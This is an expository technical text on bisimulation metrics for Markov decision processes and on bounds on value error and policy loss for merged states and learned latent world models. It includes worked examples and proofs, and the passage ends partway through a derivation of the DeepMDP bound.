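# Bisimulation metrics and value-loss bounds for world models with a learned latent space

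## Background: decision processes, merged states and learned latent models

A bisimulation metric is a distance between the states of a decision process. It is small when two states yield similar rewards now and lead to similar states later. These metrics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. Researchers use them to shrink a problem by merging states that are close together, then solve the smaller problem. For a process whose rules are fully known, a theorem from 2004 bounds the difference between a state's value in the merged problem and its value in the original.

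An agent uses a world model, a learned imitation of its environment, to predict and plan. Many world models work in a latent space, a compressed representation that a neural network learns from data. Researchers have tried to extend the 2004 theorem to these models in several ways.

### Decision processes and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice under uncertainty. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state:

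$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s, \pi\Big].$$

The best achievable value, $V^*$, is the unique solution of the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big(R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big).$$

A master's thesis by Ferns (2003), *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, contains a process small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. In state 0, both actions give a reward of 0.5 and lead to state 1. In state 1, action $a$ gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to state 0, while $b$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 0 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 1 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and action $b$ in state 1, the Bellman equation becomes two linear equations with the solution $V^*(0) \approx 7.62$ and $V^*(1) \approx 7.91$. An agent that always took $a$ in state 1 would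 have a discounted return of only 3.11 from state 0 and 2.89 from state 1.

The discount factor can change which action is best. In another of Ferns's examples, the agent chooses once among three corridors. The first gives a reward of 2 per step after a short wait, the second gives 10 per step after a longer wait, and the third gives 11 per step, starting one step later than the second. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the first corridor is best, with a value of 0.1 against 0.004 for the second. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the second is best, with a value of 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. The discount factor also sets the scale for judging any error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

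### Merging states

Standard solution methods sweep through every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. State abstraction is the usual remedy: a map sends the original states to fewer or simpler ones. In its oldest form the map is a partition of $S$ into blocks, where $\rho(s)$ denotes the block that contains $s$. The blocks become the states of a new process, the aggregate MDP, which keeps the same actions and discount factor. Its rewards and transitions are averages over each block:

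$$R(C,a) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s \in C} R(s,a), \qquad P(D \mid C,a) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s \in C} \sum_{s' \in D} P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Equal weights are a convention. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) allows any weights that sum to one within a block.

Merging both states of the two-state process leaves a single block. Action $a$ gives a reward of 0.3 and $b$ gives 0.75, and every transition returns to the same block. The best plan is to always take $b$, which has value $0.75/(1-0.9) = 7.5$. The true values were 7.62 and 7.91, so the merged process underestimates the value by 0.12 in one state and 0.41 in the other.

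Some partitions of the state space merge states without losing any information needed to solve the MDP. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that finds the coarsest suitable refinement of any starting partition. The result defines a reduced MDP that can be used to solve the original. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) compared several notions of state equivalence and settled on bisimulation as the most appropriate. Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes. Larsen and Skou adapted it to probabilistic systems in 1991, and the MDP version adds rewards.

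A bisimulation relation is an equivalence relation on $S$ under which any two related states $s$ and $s'$ satisfy, for every action $a$,

$$R(s,a) = R(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a) \ \text{ for every equivalence class } C.$$

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relation links them. The definition of the classes refers to the classes themselves, so an algorithm has to find them by refinement. It starts with all states in one block and splits blocks until, for each action, the states in a block have the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to each block. This takes on the order of $|A||S|^3$ operations.

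The second condition applies to classes of states, so two states can be bisimilar even if they never lead to the same state, as long as the states they lead to are equivalent. This is a large part of why bisimulation is appealing for agents that learn from camera images. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, consider observations that mix a task-relevant state with noise, such as a video playing in the background. The noise evolves independently and has no effect on reward, so two observations that differ only in the noise are bisimilar, and an agent can safely treat them as one.

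Givan, Dean and Greig showed that two bisimilar states have the same optimal value $V^*$. Ferns points out that their values $V^{\pi}$ under an arbitrary policy $\pi$ can differ, because $\pi$ may choose quite different actions in the two states.

### Why exact equivalence is fragile

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), which was first presented in 2004 and contains the theorem, illustrates the problem with an example that has four states and one action. States $s$, $t$ and $u$ give no reward, and state $v$ gives a positive reward. The process moves from $s$ to $u$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $v$, and from $t$ to $u$ with probability $q$ and otherwise to $v$. States $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar only if $p = q$ exactly, however small the reward in $v$.

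Suppose $v$ gives a reward of 1 per step, $u$ and $v$ each lead only back to themselves, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $v$ has value 10, $u$ has value 0, and $s$ has value $9(1-p)$. With $p = 0.500$ and $q = 0.501$, the values of $s$ and $t$ are 4.500 and 4.491. Almost any application could merge $s$ and $t$, but the bisimulation relation separates them as completely as it separates $s$ from $v$.

Estimating the probabilities makes this worse. Suppose $p$ and $q$ both equal 0.5, so that $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar, and an agent estimates each probability from 1,000 observed transitions. The two counts match exactly less than 2 percent of the time. Otherwise, the estimated process puts $s$ and $t$ in different classes, and more data only makes an exact tie rarer. Once $s$ and $t$ are in different classes, any two states that reach them with different probabilities must be separated too. Ferns, Castro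 and colleagues (2012) warn in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* that slight numerical differences can produce vastly different partitions.

Dean, Givan and Leach had proposed to fix this in 1997 by grouping states whose rewards and transition probabilities agree to within a tolerance. This required a more general kind of model, in which rewards and probabilities are intervals. The 2004 paper instead replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric, which is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows smoothly as their rewards and probabilities differ more. A distance also suits continuous descriptions of the world, for which, as Luo and colleagues note, a partition would need infinitely many classes.

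### Latent world models

One frame of an Atari game has 33,600 pixels, but an agent can play Pong knowing only the positions and velocities of three objects. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to motivate learning a smaller description. A latent world model has an encoder $\phi$, which maps an observation or state $s$ to a point $z = \phi(s)$ in the latent space. It also has a latent transition function $\bar P(z' \mid z,a)$ and a latent reward function $\bar R(z,a)$, which make the latent space an MDP with its own value functions. The policy $\bar\pi$ takes only $z$ as input, so the agent acts in the real environment by encoding each observation and applying $\bar\pi$ to the result. To plan, it starts from one encoded observation and applies $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ repeatedly, without predicting pixels.

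Models in practice vary around this core. In the survey *World Models* (2026), the decision-making part can be a policy network, a value function or a planner that evaluates imagined futures. The recurrent state-space models that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes combine a deterministic memory with a random latent variable, so the latent state depends on the history as well as on the latest image. Some models have no reward function. The planners that *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examines instead score a plan by the squared distance between the last predicted latent point and the encoding of a goal. A theorem about rewards does not apply there until someone defines a reward.

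A partition is a special case of an encoder, one whose outputs are block labels. The aggregate MDP is derived from the true one by averaging, whereas in a learned model $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ are neural networks fitted to samples. Training often fits the encoder at the same time (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), so the latent space changes while the model is learning to predict in it.

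A natural test of such a model is whether encoding the current state and predicting the next latent point gives the same result as letting the environment take its step and encoding the outcome. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) requires this agreement and also requires the encoder to recover all information about the state, whatever the task. Bisimulation is a weaker requirement. Luo and colleagues require of an encoder that some latent reward function reproduces the true rewards and that some latent transition function reproduces the true distribution of the next encoding. These are the two conditions of the bisimulation relation, with latent points in place of classes. An encoder that met both exactly would merge only bisimilar states. Trained encoders meet them approximately, so any guarantee has to account for the size of the error.

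### Value error and policy loss

Two different things can go wrong when an agent relies on a simplified process. The process may assign the wrong value to a state. This is the value error, and for optimal values its worst case is

$$\max_{s} \big|V^*(s) - \bar V^*(\phi(s))\big|,$$

where $\bar V^*$ is the optimal value function of the abstract or latent process. The process may also recommend bad actions. If $\bar\pi^*$ is the best policy in the simplified process, the policy loss at $s$ is $V^*(s) - V^{\bar\pi^*}(s)$, with both terms measured in the true process.

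The single-block version of the two-state example has a value error of 0.41. Its policy loss is zero, because its optimal policy, "always $b$", is also optimal in the original.

The loss from following a policy computed after merging states can exceed the error in the merged values. Take two states $x$ and $y$ that each lead only to themselves, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, while $b$ gives 0 in $x$ and 0.9 in $y$. The optimal values of $x$ and $y$ are therefore 10 and 9. Merging the states with equal weights gives a reward of 0.5 for $a$ and 0.45 for $b$, so $a$ is optimal in the merged process and the merged state has value 5. This value differs from the true optimal values by at most 5, but an agent that starts in $y$ and always takes $a$ receives no reward, a loss of 9.

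Showing that a small value error leads to a small policy loss therefore takes further argument. For one of their abstractions, Abel and colleagues first show that each action's value in the abstract process is close to its true value, then that the action with the highest abstract value is nearly optimal. Finally, they add up the loss from choosing nearly optimal actions at every step. They note that earlier work on bisimulation metrics bounded differences in value, while theirs bounds the suboptimality of behaviour. In the early experiments on these metrics, Ferns, Castro and colleagues measured the largest gap between a state's optimal value and its cluster's value, but did not report how well the resulting policies performed.

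The distinction between value error and policy loss is easy to lose in later work. The first bound of Gelada and colleagues compares the true and latent values of the same policy, so it does not show whether a better policy exists and cannot guarantee that this one is close to optimal. Their theorem on policy loss is in an appendix, included "for completeness". *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) aims directly to keep the best abstract policy optimal in the original process.

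### What the classical setting takes as known

The 2004 paper restricts itself to "a fixed, known MDP", so the metric can be computed from the rewards and transition probabilities, the partition from the metric, and the aggregate process from the partition. An agent with a latent world model is given none of these. It sees sampled transitions, its encoder merges states, and the distances in its latent space should equal the bisimulation distances but at best approximate them. Its policy also changes during training, which alters the data it collects. The question is which steps of the classical proof rely on a known partition and metric, and what error each of those steps introduces when the agent has to learn them.

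## The bisimulation metric and its value bound for a known partition

A distance between two states has to compare their rewards and their distributions over next states. For rewards, the absolute difference is enough. Comparing the distributions is circular, because it depends on how similar the next states are, which is what the distance is supposed to measure. Ferns and colleagues (2004) handle this by using the Wasserstein distance, which turns any distance between states into a distance between distributions, and defining the state distance through a fixed-point equation.

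### The Wasserstein distance

Ferns (2007), in *State-Similarity Metrics for Continuous Markov Decision Processes*, explains the Wasserstein distance with a pile of sand and a hole of the same volume. The distribution $P$ describes how the sand lies, and $Q$ describes the shape of the hole. Moving one unit of sand from $u$ to $v$ costs $d(u,v)$. A transport plan $\lambda$, also called a coupling, fixes how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

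$$W_d(P,Q) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \sum_{u,v} \lambda(u,v)\, d(u,v) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_v \lambda(u,v) = P(u), \;\; \sum_u \lambda(u,v) = Q(v).$$

This is a linear program, and its dual gives the same number as a maximum:

$$W_d(P,Q) = \max_f \sum_u \big(P(u) - Q(u)\big) f(u) \quad\text{with}\quad f(u) - f(v) \le d(u,v) \text{ for all } u,v.$$

The proofs below apply the dual to a value function. If a function $f$ differs between any two states by at most their distance, then its expected values under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $W_d(P,Q)$.

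The total variation distance, half the sum of $|P(s)-Q(s)|$ over all states $s$, is easier to compute than the Wasserstein distance but ignores how similar the states are. If one action always leads to $u$ and another always leads to a different state $v$, the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is 1, even when $u$ and $v$ are bisimilar. The Wasserstein distance is $d(u,v)$, which is 0 when $u$ and $v$ are bisimilar.

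### The metric as a fixed point

Take rewards between 0 and 1 and positive weights with $c_R + c_T \le 1$. The operator $F$ turns one distance between states into another:

$$F(d)(s,t) = \max_{a}\Big(c_R\,|R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big).$$

The bisimulation metric is the distance that $F$ leaves unchanged, $d = F(d)$. Ferns and colleagues suggest $c_T = \gamma$ and $c_R = 1-\gamma$ as natural weights. With these, every distance lies between 0 and 1.

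We compute the metric by starting from $d_0 = 0$ and applying $F$ repeatedly. The first iterate, $d_1$, contains only differences in immediate reward. The second adds differences in the rewards one step later, and so on. The 2004 paper shows that these iterates increase towards a least fixed point. A later argument shows that it is the only fixed point. If two distances differ by at most $x$ on every pair of states, then the optimal transport costs also differ by at most $x$, because the total mass is 1. $F$ multiplies these costs by $c_T$, so its outputs differ by at most $c_T x$. Repeated application therefore shrinks any difference towards zero, and $d_n$ is within $c_T^n$ of the metric. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 44 iterations at $c_T = 0.9$ and 459 at $c_T = 0.99$.

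At the fixed point, two states have distance zero only if their rewards agree and $W_d = 0$ for every action. The second condition holds exactly when both states have the same probability of reaching each class of states that are at distance zero from one another. These are the two conditions of the bisimulation relation.

Each iteration solves one transport problem for every pair of states and every action. The 2004 paper puts the total cost at

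$$O\!\left(|A|\,|S|^4 \log|S| \cdot \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln c_T}\right)$$

for accuracy $\delta$, counting $|S|^2\log|S|$ operations per transport problem. In their follow-up on computing state similarity, Ferns and colleagues give $|S|^3 \log|S|$ as the worst case for one transport problem, which multiplies the total by another factor of $|S|$.

The follow-up also timed the exact method at $\gamma = 0.9$. It took 41 seconds on a grid world with 36 states and 1,024 seconds on a coffee-delivery robot with 64 states, and it failed on a grid world with 100 states. A version that needs less computation drew ten transitions for each state and action and matched the samples one to one. It took 627 seconds for 100 states and 2,409 seconds for 196. Where the exact metric was available, the two methods gave clusters of almost identical quality.

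### Distance bounds the difference in value

The 2004 paper's first theorem says that if $\gamma \le c_T$, then for all states $s$ and $t$

$$c_R\,|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t).$$

The proof follows value iteration, the algorithm that starts from $V_0 = 0$ and sets $V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \big(R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_u P(u \mid s,a) V_n(u)\big)$. The claim is that $c_R|V_n(s) - V_n(t)| \le d_n(s,t)$ at every step $n$. At $n = 0$ both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds at $n$. Two maxima over the same set of actions differ by no more than the largest difference for a single action, so

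$$c_R|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(t)| \le \max_a\Big(c_R|R(s,a)-R(t,a)| + c_T\Big|\sum_u \big(P(u \mid s,a) - P(u \mid t,a)\big) f(u)\Big|\Big),$$

where $f(u) = \frac{c_R\gamma}{c_T}V_n(u)$. Since $\gamma \le c_T$, differences in $f$ are no larger than differences in $c_R V_n$, and by assumption those are at most $d_n$. So $f$ satisfies the constraint of the dual transport problem, and the sum is at most $W_{d_n}$. The right-hand side is then at most $F(d_n)(s,t)$, which is $d_{n+1}(s,t)$. Letting $n$ grow gives the theorem.

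The proof compares each action in $s$ with the same action in $t$. This works for optimal values because every action is available in both states. The proof does not cover the values of a fixed policy, for which later researchers defined an on-policy metric $d_\pi$.

The four-state process from the background section shows that the bound can be exact. Let the chance of reaching the rewarding state $v$ rather than the worthless state $u$ be 0.50 from $s$ and 0.52 from $t$. Take $\gamma = c_T = 0.9$ and $c_R = 0.1$. Since $u$ and $v$ lead only back to themselves, their fixed-point equation is $d(u,v) = 0.1 + 0.9\,d(u,v)$, so $d(u,v) = 1$. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.02 of the mass from $u$ to $v$, so the Wasserstein distance between them is $0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$. Then $d(s,t) = 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$, and the theorem bounds the value gap by $0.018/0.1 = 0.18$.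 The true values are 4.50 and 4.68, which differ by exactly 0.18.

It can also be far too large. In the two-state process from the background section, the optimal values differ by only 0.29. With the same weights, the fixed-point equation is

$$d = \max(0.04 + 0.9d,\; 0.05 + 0.72d),$$

with one term for each action, and its solution is $d = 0.4$. The theorem therefore allows a gap of 4. The larger term belongs to action $a$, which an optimal agent never takes in state 1. The maximum over actions includes bad actions as well as good ones, and a difference between two bad actions can set the distance.

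### The bound for merged states

The second theorem concerns the aggregate MDP. Let $g(s)$ be the average distance from $s$ to the members of its block, including $s$ itself. If $\gamma \le c_T$, then

$$c_R\,\big|V^*(s) - \bar V^*(\rho(s))\big| \le g(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_u g(u).$$

The argument separates two sources of error. Let $e$ be the largest value error over all states, and fix a state $s$ and an action. The block's reward and transition probabilities are averages over its members $s'$. By the reasoning in the first proof, replacing $s$ by $s'$ changes the reward plus the discounted true value of the next state by at most $d(s,s')/c_R$. Averaged over the block, this is $g(s)/c_R$. The aggregate process also uses merged values for the next state where the true values should stand, which adds at most $\gamma e$. So $e \le \max_u g(u)/c_R + \gamma e$, which gives

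$$e \le \frac{\max_u g(u)}{c_R(1-\gamma)}.$$

Substituting this for the next-state error gives the theorem. The proof requires the exact metric and an aggregate process that consists of exact averages.

The error can actually grow by the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose states $x$ and $y$ have a single action that always leads to $y$, with a reward of 0.6 in $x$ and 0.5 in $y$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, their values are 5.1 and 5.0. The merged state earns 0.55 per step forever, so its value is 5.5, which is higher than both. The real process stays in $y$ after the first step, but the aggregate process gives $x$ half the weight at every step, so it overestimates each later reward by 0.05. With $c_R = 0.1$, the distance $d(x,y)$ is 0.01 and $g$ is 0.005 for both states. The theorem allows an error of $(0.005 + 9 \times 0.005)/0.1 = 0.5$, which equals the actual error at $y$.

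Ferns and colleagues build clusters by choosing seed states and grouping every state within distance $\varepsilon$ of a seed. Any two members are then within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so $g(s) \le 2\varepsilon$ and

$$\big|V^*(s) - \bar V^*(\rho(s))\big| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{c_R(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $c_R = 1-\gamma$, the bound becomes $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 2, and the largest possible value is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 200 and the largest possible value is 100, so the bound is vacuous because it exceeds the whole range of values.

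One of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the units, because with these weights a distance of 0.01 allows a value gap of 1 percent of the value range. The other factor comes from the error that recurs at every step. As a share of the value range, the cluster bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so it becomes vacuous once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.05 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

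Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, also find that the classical metric gives loose aggregation bounds at large discount factors. They apply the same fixed-point equation to a state of one MDP and a state of another, and prove that the resulting distance bounds the difference between the two optimal values. This lets them compare a state directly with its block in the aggregate process, which they report gives tighter aggregation bounds. No bound for $x$ and $y$ can be below 0.5, though, because 0.5 is the actual error.

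### The grid experiment

The 2004 paper compares the bounds with true errors on a 5×5 grid with five actions: north, south, east, west and stay. The next cell is a random neighbour. Moving south earns a reward of 0.1 to 0.4 depending on the row, moving east earns 0.5 to 0.59 depending on the column, staying in the southeast corner earns 1, and everything else earns 0. Ferns and colleagues computed all pairwise distances with $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$, grew clusters for values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, solved each aggregate process, and recorded the largest value error.

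They ran this at $\gamma = 0.1$, 0.5 and 0.9. The theorem's bound, which uses average distances within blocks, was much tighter than the simple cluster bound, and its curve had much the same shape as the true error. Both bounds loosened as $\gamma$ grew. The simple bound passed the largest possible value at $\varepsilon = 0.45$ for $\gamma = 0.1$, at 0.25 for $\gamma = 0.5$, and at 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.9$. They left the simple bound off the graph for $\gamma = 0.9$ to keep the other curves readable, but the error axis still runs to 100, ten times the largest possible value.

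The experiment also tested a second metric, which applies $F$ only once, starting from a distance of 1 between any two states that are not bisimilar. This replaces the Wasserstein distance with total variation over bisimulation classes, and the computation ran 100 to 10,000 times faster. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the two metrics produced aggregate processes of similar size, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the one-step metric jumped from merging nothing to merging the whole grid into one state.

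The test used only a small grid of 25 cells, but it shows that the shape of the bound's curve can indicate where merging starts to increase the error, even when the bound's magnitude is useless as an estimate of that error. Like the follow-up experiments, it measured value error, not policy loss.

### From value error to policy loss

An agent that plans in the aggregate process takes the action with the highest value there. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the true value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and suppose the agent's estimates $\hat Q(s,a)$ are all within $\eta$ of it. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest estimate and $a^*$ the best action. Then

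$$Q^*(s,\hat a) \ge \hat Q(s,\hat a) - \eta \ge \hat Q(s,a^*) - \eta \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 2\eta.$$

So choosing $\hat a$ once costs at most $2\eta$. The agent makes such a choice at every step, and the discounted total is at most

$$2\eta + \gamma\, 2\eta + \gamma^2\, 2\eta + \dots = \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* brought a bound of this kind from dynamic programming to machine learning and tightened it slightly. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a factor of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which they describe as probably loose, for an agent that has approximate state values and looks one step ahead in the true process.

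A process with a single state attains the bound for action values. Suppose action $a$ gives a reward of 0.6, action $b$ gives 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The true action values are 6.0 and 5.9. If the agent estimates both at 5.95 and breaks the tie in favour of $b$, each estimate is off by 0.05, and the agent's discounted return is 5 instead of 6. This loss of 1 equals the bound, $2 \times 0.05/0.1$.

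The proof of the merging theorem also covers action values, because the metric takes the maximum over all actions and so limits the error for each of them. Setting $\eta = 2\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$ gives a policy loss of at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{c_R(1-\gamma)^2},$$

or $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^3$ with $c_R = 1-\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Value-error bound, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Policy-loss bound, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Policy-loss bound is vacuous from |
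|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | $\varepsilon = 0.0625$ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 40 | $\varepsilon = 0.0025$ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 40,000 | $\varepsilon = 0.000025$ |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, clusters of radius 0.01 still have an informative bound on value error but a vacuous one on policy loss. Each step of the derivation is exact for some process, but there may be no single process for which all the steps are exact, so these figures may well overstate the worst case.

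### Matching different actions

The metric compares each action only with the action of the same name, so it misses symmetries. In a corridor with a reward at the centre, going left from the right end is like going right from the left end, but the metric treats the two ends as different. In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden define a lax bisimulation metric that lets each action in one state be matched with the closest action in the other. This metric is never larger than the ordinary one and still bounds the difference in optimal value, so its bound is at least as tight.

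For clusters of radius $\varepsilon$, they bound the value error by $4\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$, twice the bound for the ordinary metric. They compared the two metrics on a cross-shaped grid with a centre cell and four arms of six cells each, halving $\varepsilon$ for the lax metric to make the comparison fair. The number of lax clusters quickly fell to about six or seven, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. The ordinary metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, although neighbours can behave quite differently.

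Taylor and colleagues also state a result that would tighten the policy-loss bound. Under this result, any policy for the aggregate process has nearly the same value when applied to the original process, with the same error bound as for optimal values. The policy loss would then be at most twice that bound, with no extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The result fails as stated. Let $x$ lead to $u$ and $y$ lead to $w$, both without reward. In both $u$ and $w$, action $a$ gives reward 1, action $b$ gives reward 0, and either action ends the process. Then $x$ and $y$ are bisimilar. If we merge them but keep $u$ and $w$ separate, any two states in the same block are at distance zero, so the theorem's error bound is zero. But the policy that chooses $a$ in $u$ and $b$ in $w$ has value $\gamma$ in $x$, 0 in $y$, and $\gamma/2$ in the merged state. The proof assumes that a policy's values in two states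 differ by no more than their distance allows, which holds for $V^*$ but not for every policy.

Another of their theorems avoids the problem by computing the metric $\bar d$ on the aggregate process itself. If $\bar\pi^*$ is optimal there, and actions keep their names, then

$$\big|V^{\bar\pi^*}(s) - \bar V^*(\rho(s))\big| \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{s,a}|R(s,a) - \bar R(\rho(s),a)| + \frac{\gamma}{c_R}\max_{s,a} W_{\bar d}\Big),$$

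where $W_{\bar d}$ compares the true distribution over next blocks with the one that the aggregate process predicts. The partition can be arbitrary, and the metric is needed only on the small process. The error terms are now one-step prediction errors, which an agent with a learned model is better placed to estimate than distances between all pairs of original states.

### Continuous states

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, first presented in 2005, extend the metric to states that do not come from a short list, such as a robot's position or a camera image. They assume a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, and rewards and transition distributions that vary continuously with the state. The fixed point is again unique. In this version the reward difference has weight 1, so distances are in the same units as values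 and $|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$ whenever $\gamma \le c_T$. Total variation is especially poor here because two deterministic transitions to different points are at distance 1, however close the points are.

The paper's example has states between 0 and 1. Action $a$ pays $1-s$ and moves to a random point, while $b$ pays $s$ and stays put. The metric is $d(x,y) = |x-y|/(1-c_T)$, or $10|x-y|$ at $c_T = 0.9$. Solving the Bellman equation at $\gamma = 0.9$ shows that $b$ is best above about 0.76, where the value is $10s$ and the bound is exact. Below that point $a$ is best, the value changes at a rate of only 1, and the bound is ten times too large. (The paper's printed solution switches actions at 0.5, which does not satisfy the Bellman equation.)

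Cutting the interval into 100 equal bins gives clusters of diameter 0.1 in the metric. According to the paper, the merged values should be within 0.1 of the true ones. This holds here because $b$ stays in its bin and $a$ spreads evenly over all the bins, but the earlier pair $x$ and $y$ shows that it does not hold in general.

The same paper bounds how much the metric changes when the rewards or transition probabilities change. If the rewards stay the same and span a range of 1, and each transition distribution changes by at most $\tau$ in total variation, then no distance changes by more than $2c_T\tau/(1-c_T)^2$. For $\tau = 0.001$, this bound is 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 10 at $c_T = 0.9$, and 19.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 at $c_T = 0.99$. So when the discount factor is high, small errors in an agent's estimated transition probabilities can cause a large error in the metric, even without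 a neural network.

*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*, by Ferns and Precup, restates the results in a more general form, drawing on work from 2011 and 2014. Rewards need only be bounded and measurable, because a suitable notion of continuity always exists. With weights $1-c$ and $c$ for some $c \ge \gamma$, the optimal value function is Lipschitz in the metric with constant at most $1/(1-c)$.

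### The metric as an optimal value function

Ferns and Precup's main result is that the bisimulation metric is the optimal value function of another MDP. Each state of this MDP is a pair $(s,t)$ of states from the original MDP, an action $a$ applies to both members, and the reward is $c_R|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|$. The next pair comes from a coupling of the two transition distributions. Each choice of couplings gives a different MDP, and the metric is the smallest of their optimal value functions. Any other choice, such as letting the two members move independently, gives an upper bound on the metric.

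Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe this as a game. One player picks a state and an action to expose a difference in reward. The other picks a coupling to keep future differences small, and in the lax version also picks the matching action. Defining the metric as the value of the game makes it unique even at $\gamma = 1$, where $F$ no longer shrinks disagreements and may have infinitely many fixed points. The distances can then be infinite, depending on which states can reach which others. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) reduces computing the metric to solving a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities can take any values in a given set and the agent plans for the worst case.

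Treating the metric as a value function allows the use of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but exact computation still takes a lot of work because a process with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states. Ferns and Precup also show that computing the metric exactly is at least as hard as finding $V^*$. If an absorbing state with no reward is added to any process, the distance from $s$ to that state is the optimal value of $s$, up to the factor $c_R$. An algorithm that computes the exact metric for every process can therefore solve every process without merging any states.

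## Bounding value error by how well the latent model predicts

An agent that learns its model doesn't have the exact metric or averages that the 2004 proof requires. Gelada and colleagues start instead from a latent model's one-step prediction errors. A DeepMDP is a latent model trained to make these errors small. Taylor and colleagues had used similar errors for arbitrary partitions, and Asadi, Misra and Littman had proved a similar bound in 2018 for models with no encoder and a known reward function.

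### The bound and its proof

Write $\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the distribution of the next latent point when the environment takes a real step from $s$ and the agent encodes the result. The global reward loss and the global transition loss are the worst one-step errors over all states and actions:

$$L_R = \sup_{s,a}\big|R(s,a) - \bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|, \qquad L_P = \sup_{s,a} W\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big).$$

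The Wasserstein distance $W$ here uses distances in the latent space. The bound also needs a Lipschitz constant $K_V$, the most that the latent value of a policy can change per unit of latent distance. For any latent policy $\bar\pi$ with such a constant,

$$\big|Q^{\bar\pi}(s,a) - \bar Q^{\bar\pi}(\phi(s),a)\big| \le \frac{L_R + \gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

To prove it, let $e$ be the largest value of the left-hand side over all states and actions. Both action values satisfy a Bellman equation, so their difference is a reward error of at most $L_R$ plus $\gamma$ times the difference between the expected next values. Adding and subtracting $\bar V^{\bar\pi}(\phi(s'))$ splits that second difference in two:

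$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[V^{\bar\pi}(s') - \bar V^{\bar\pi}(\phi(s'))\big] \;+\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \phi P}\,\bar V^{\bar\pi}(z') - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \bar P}\,\bar V^{\bar\pi}(z')\Big).$$

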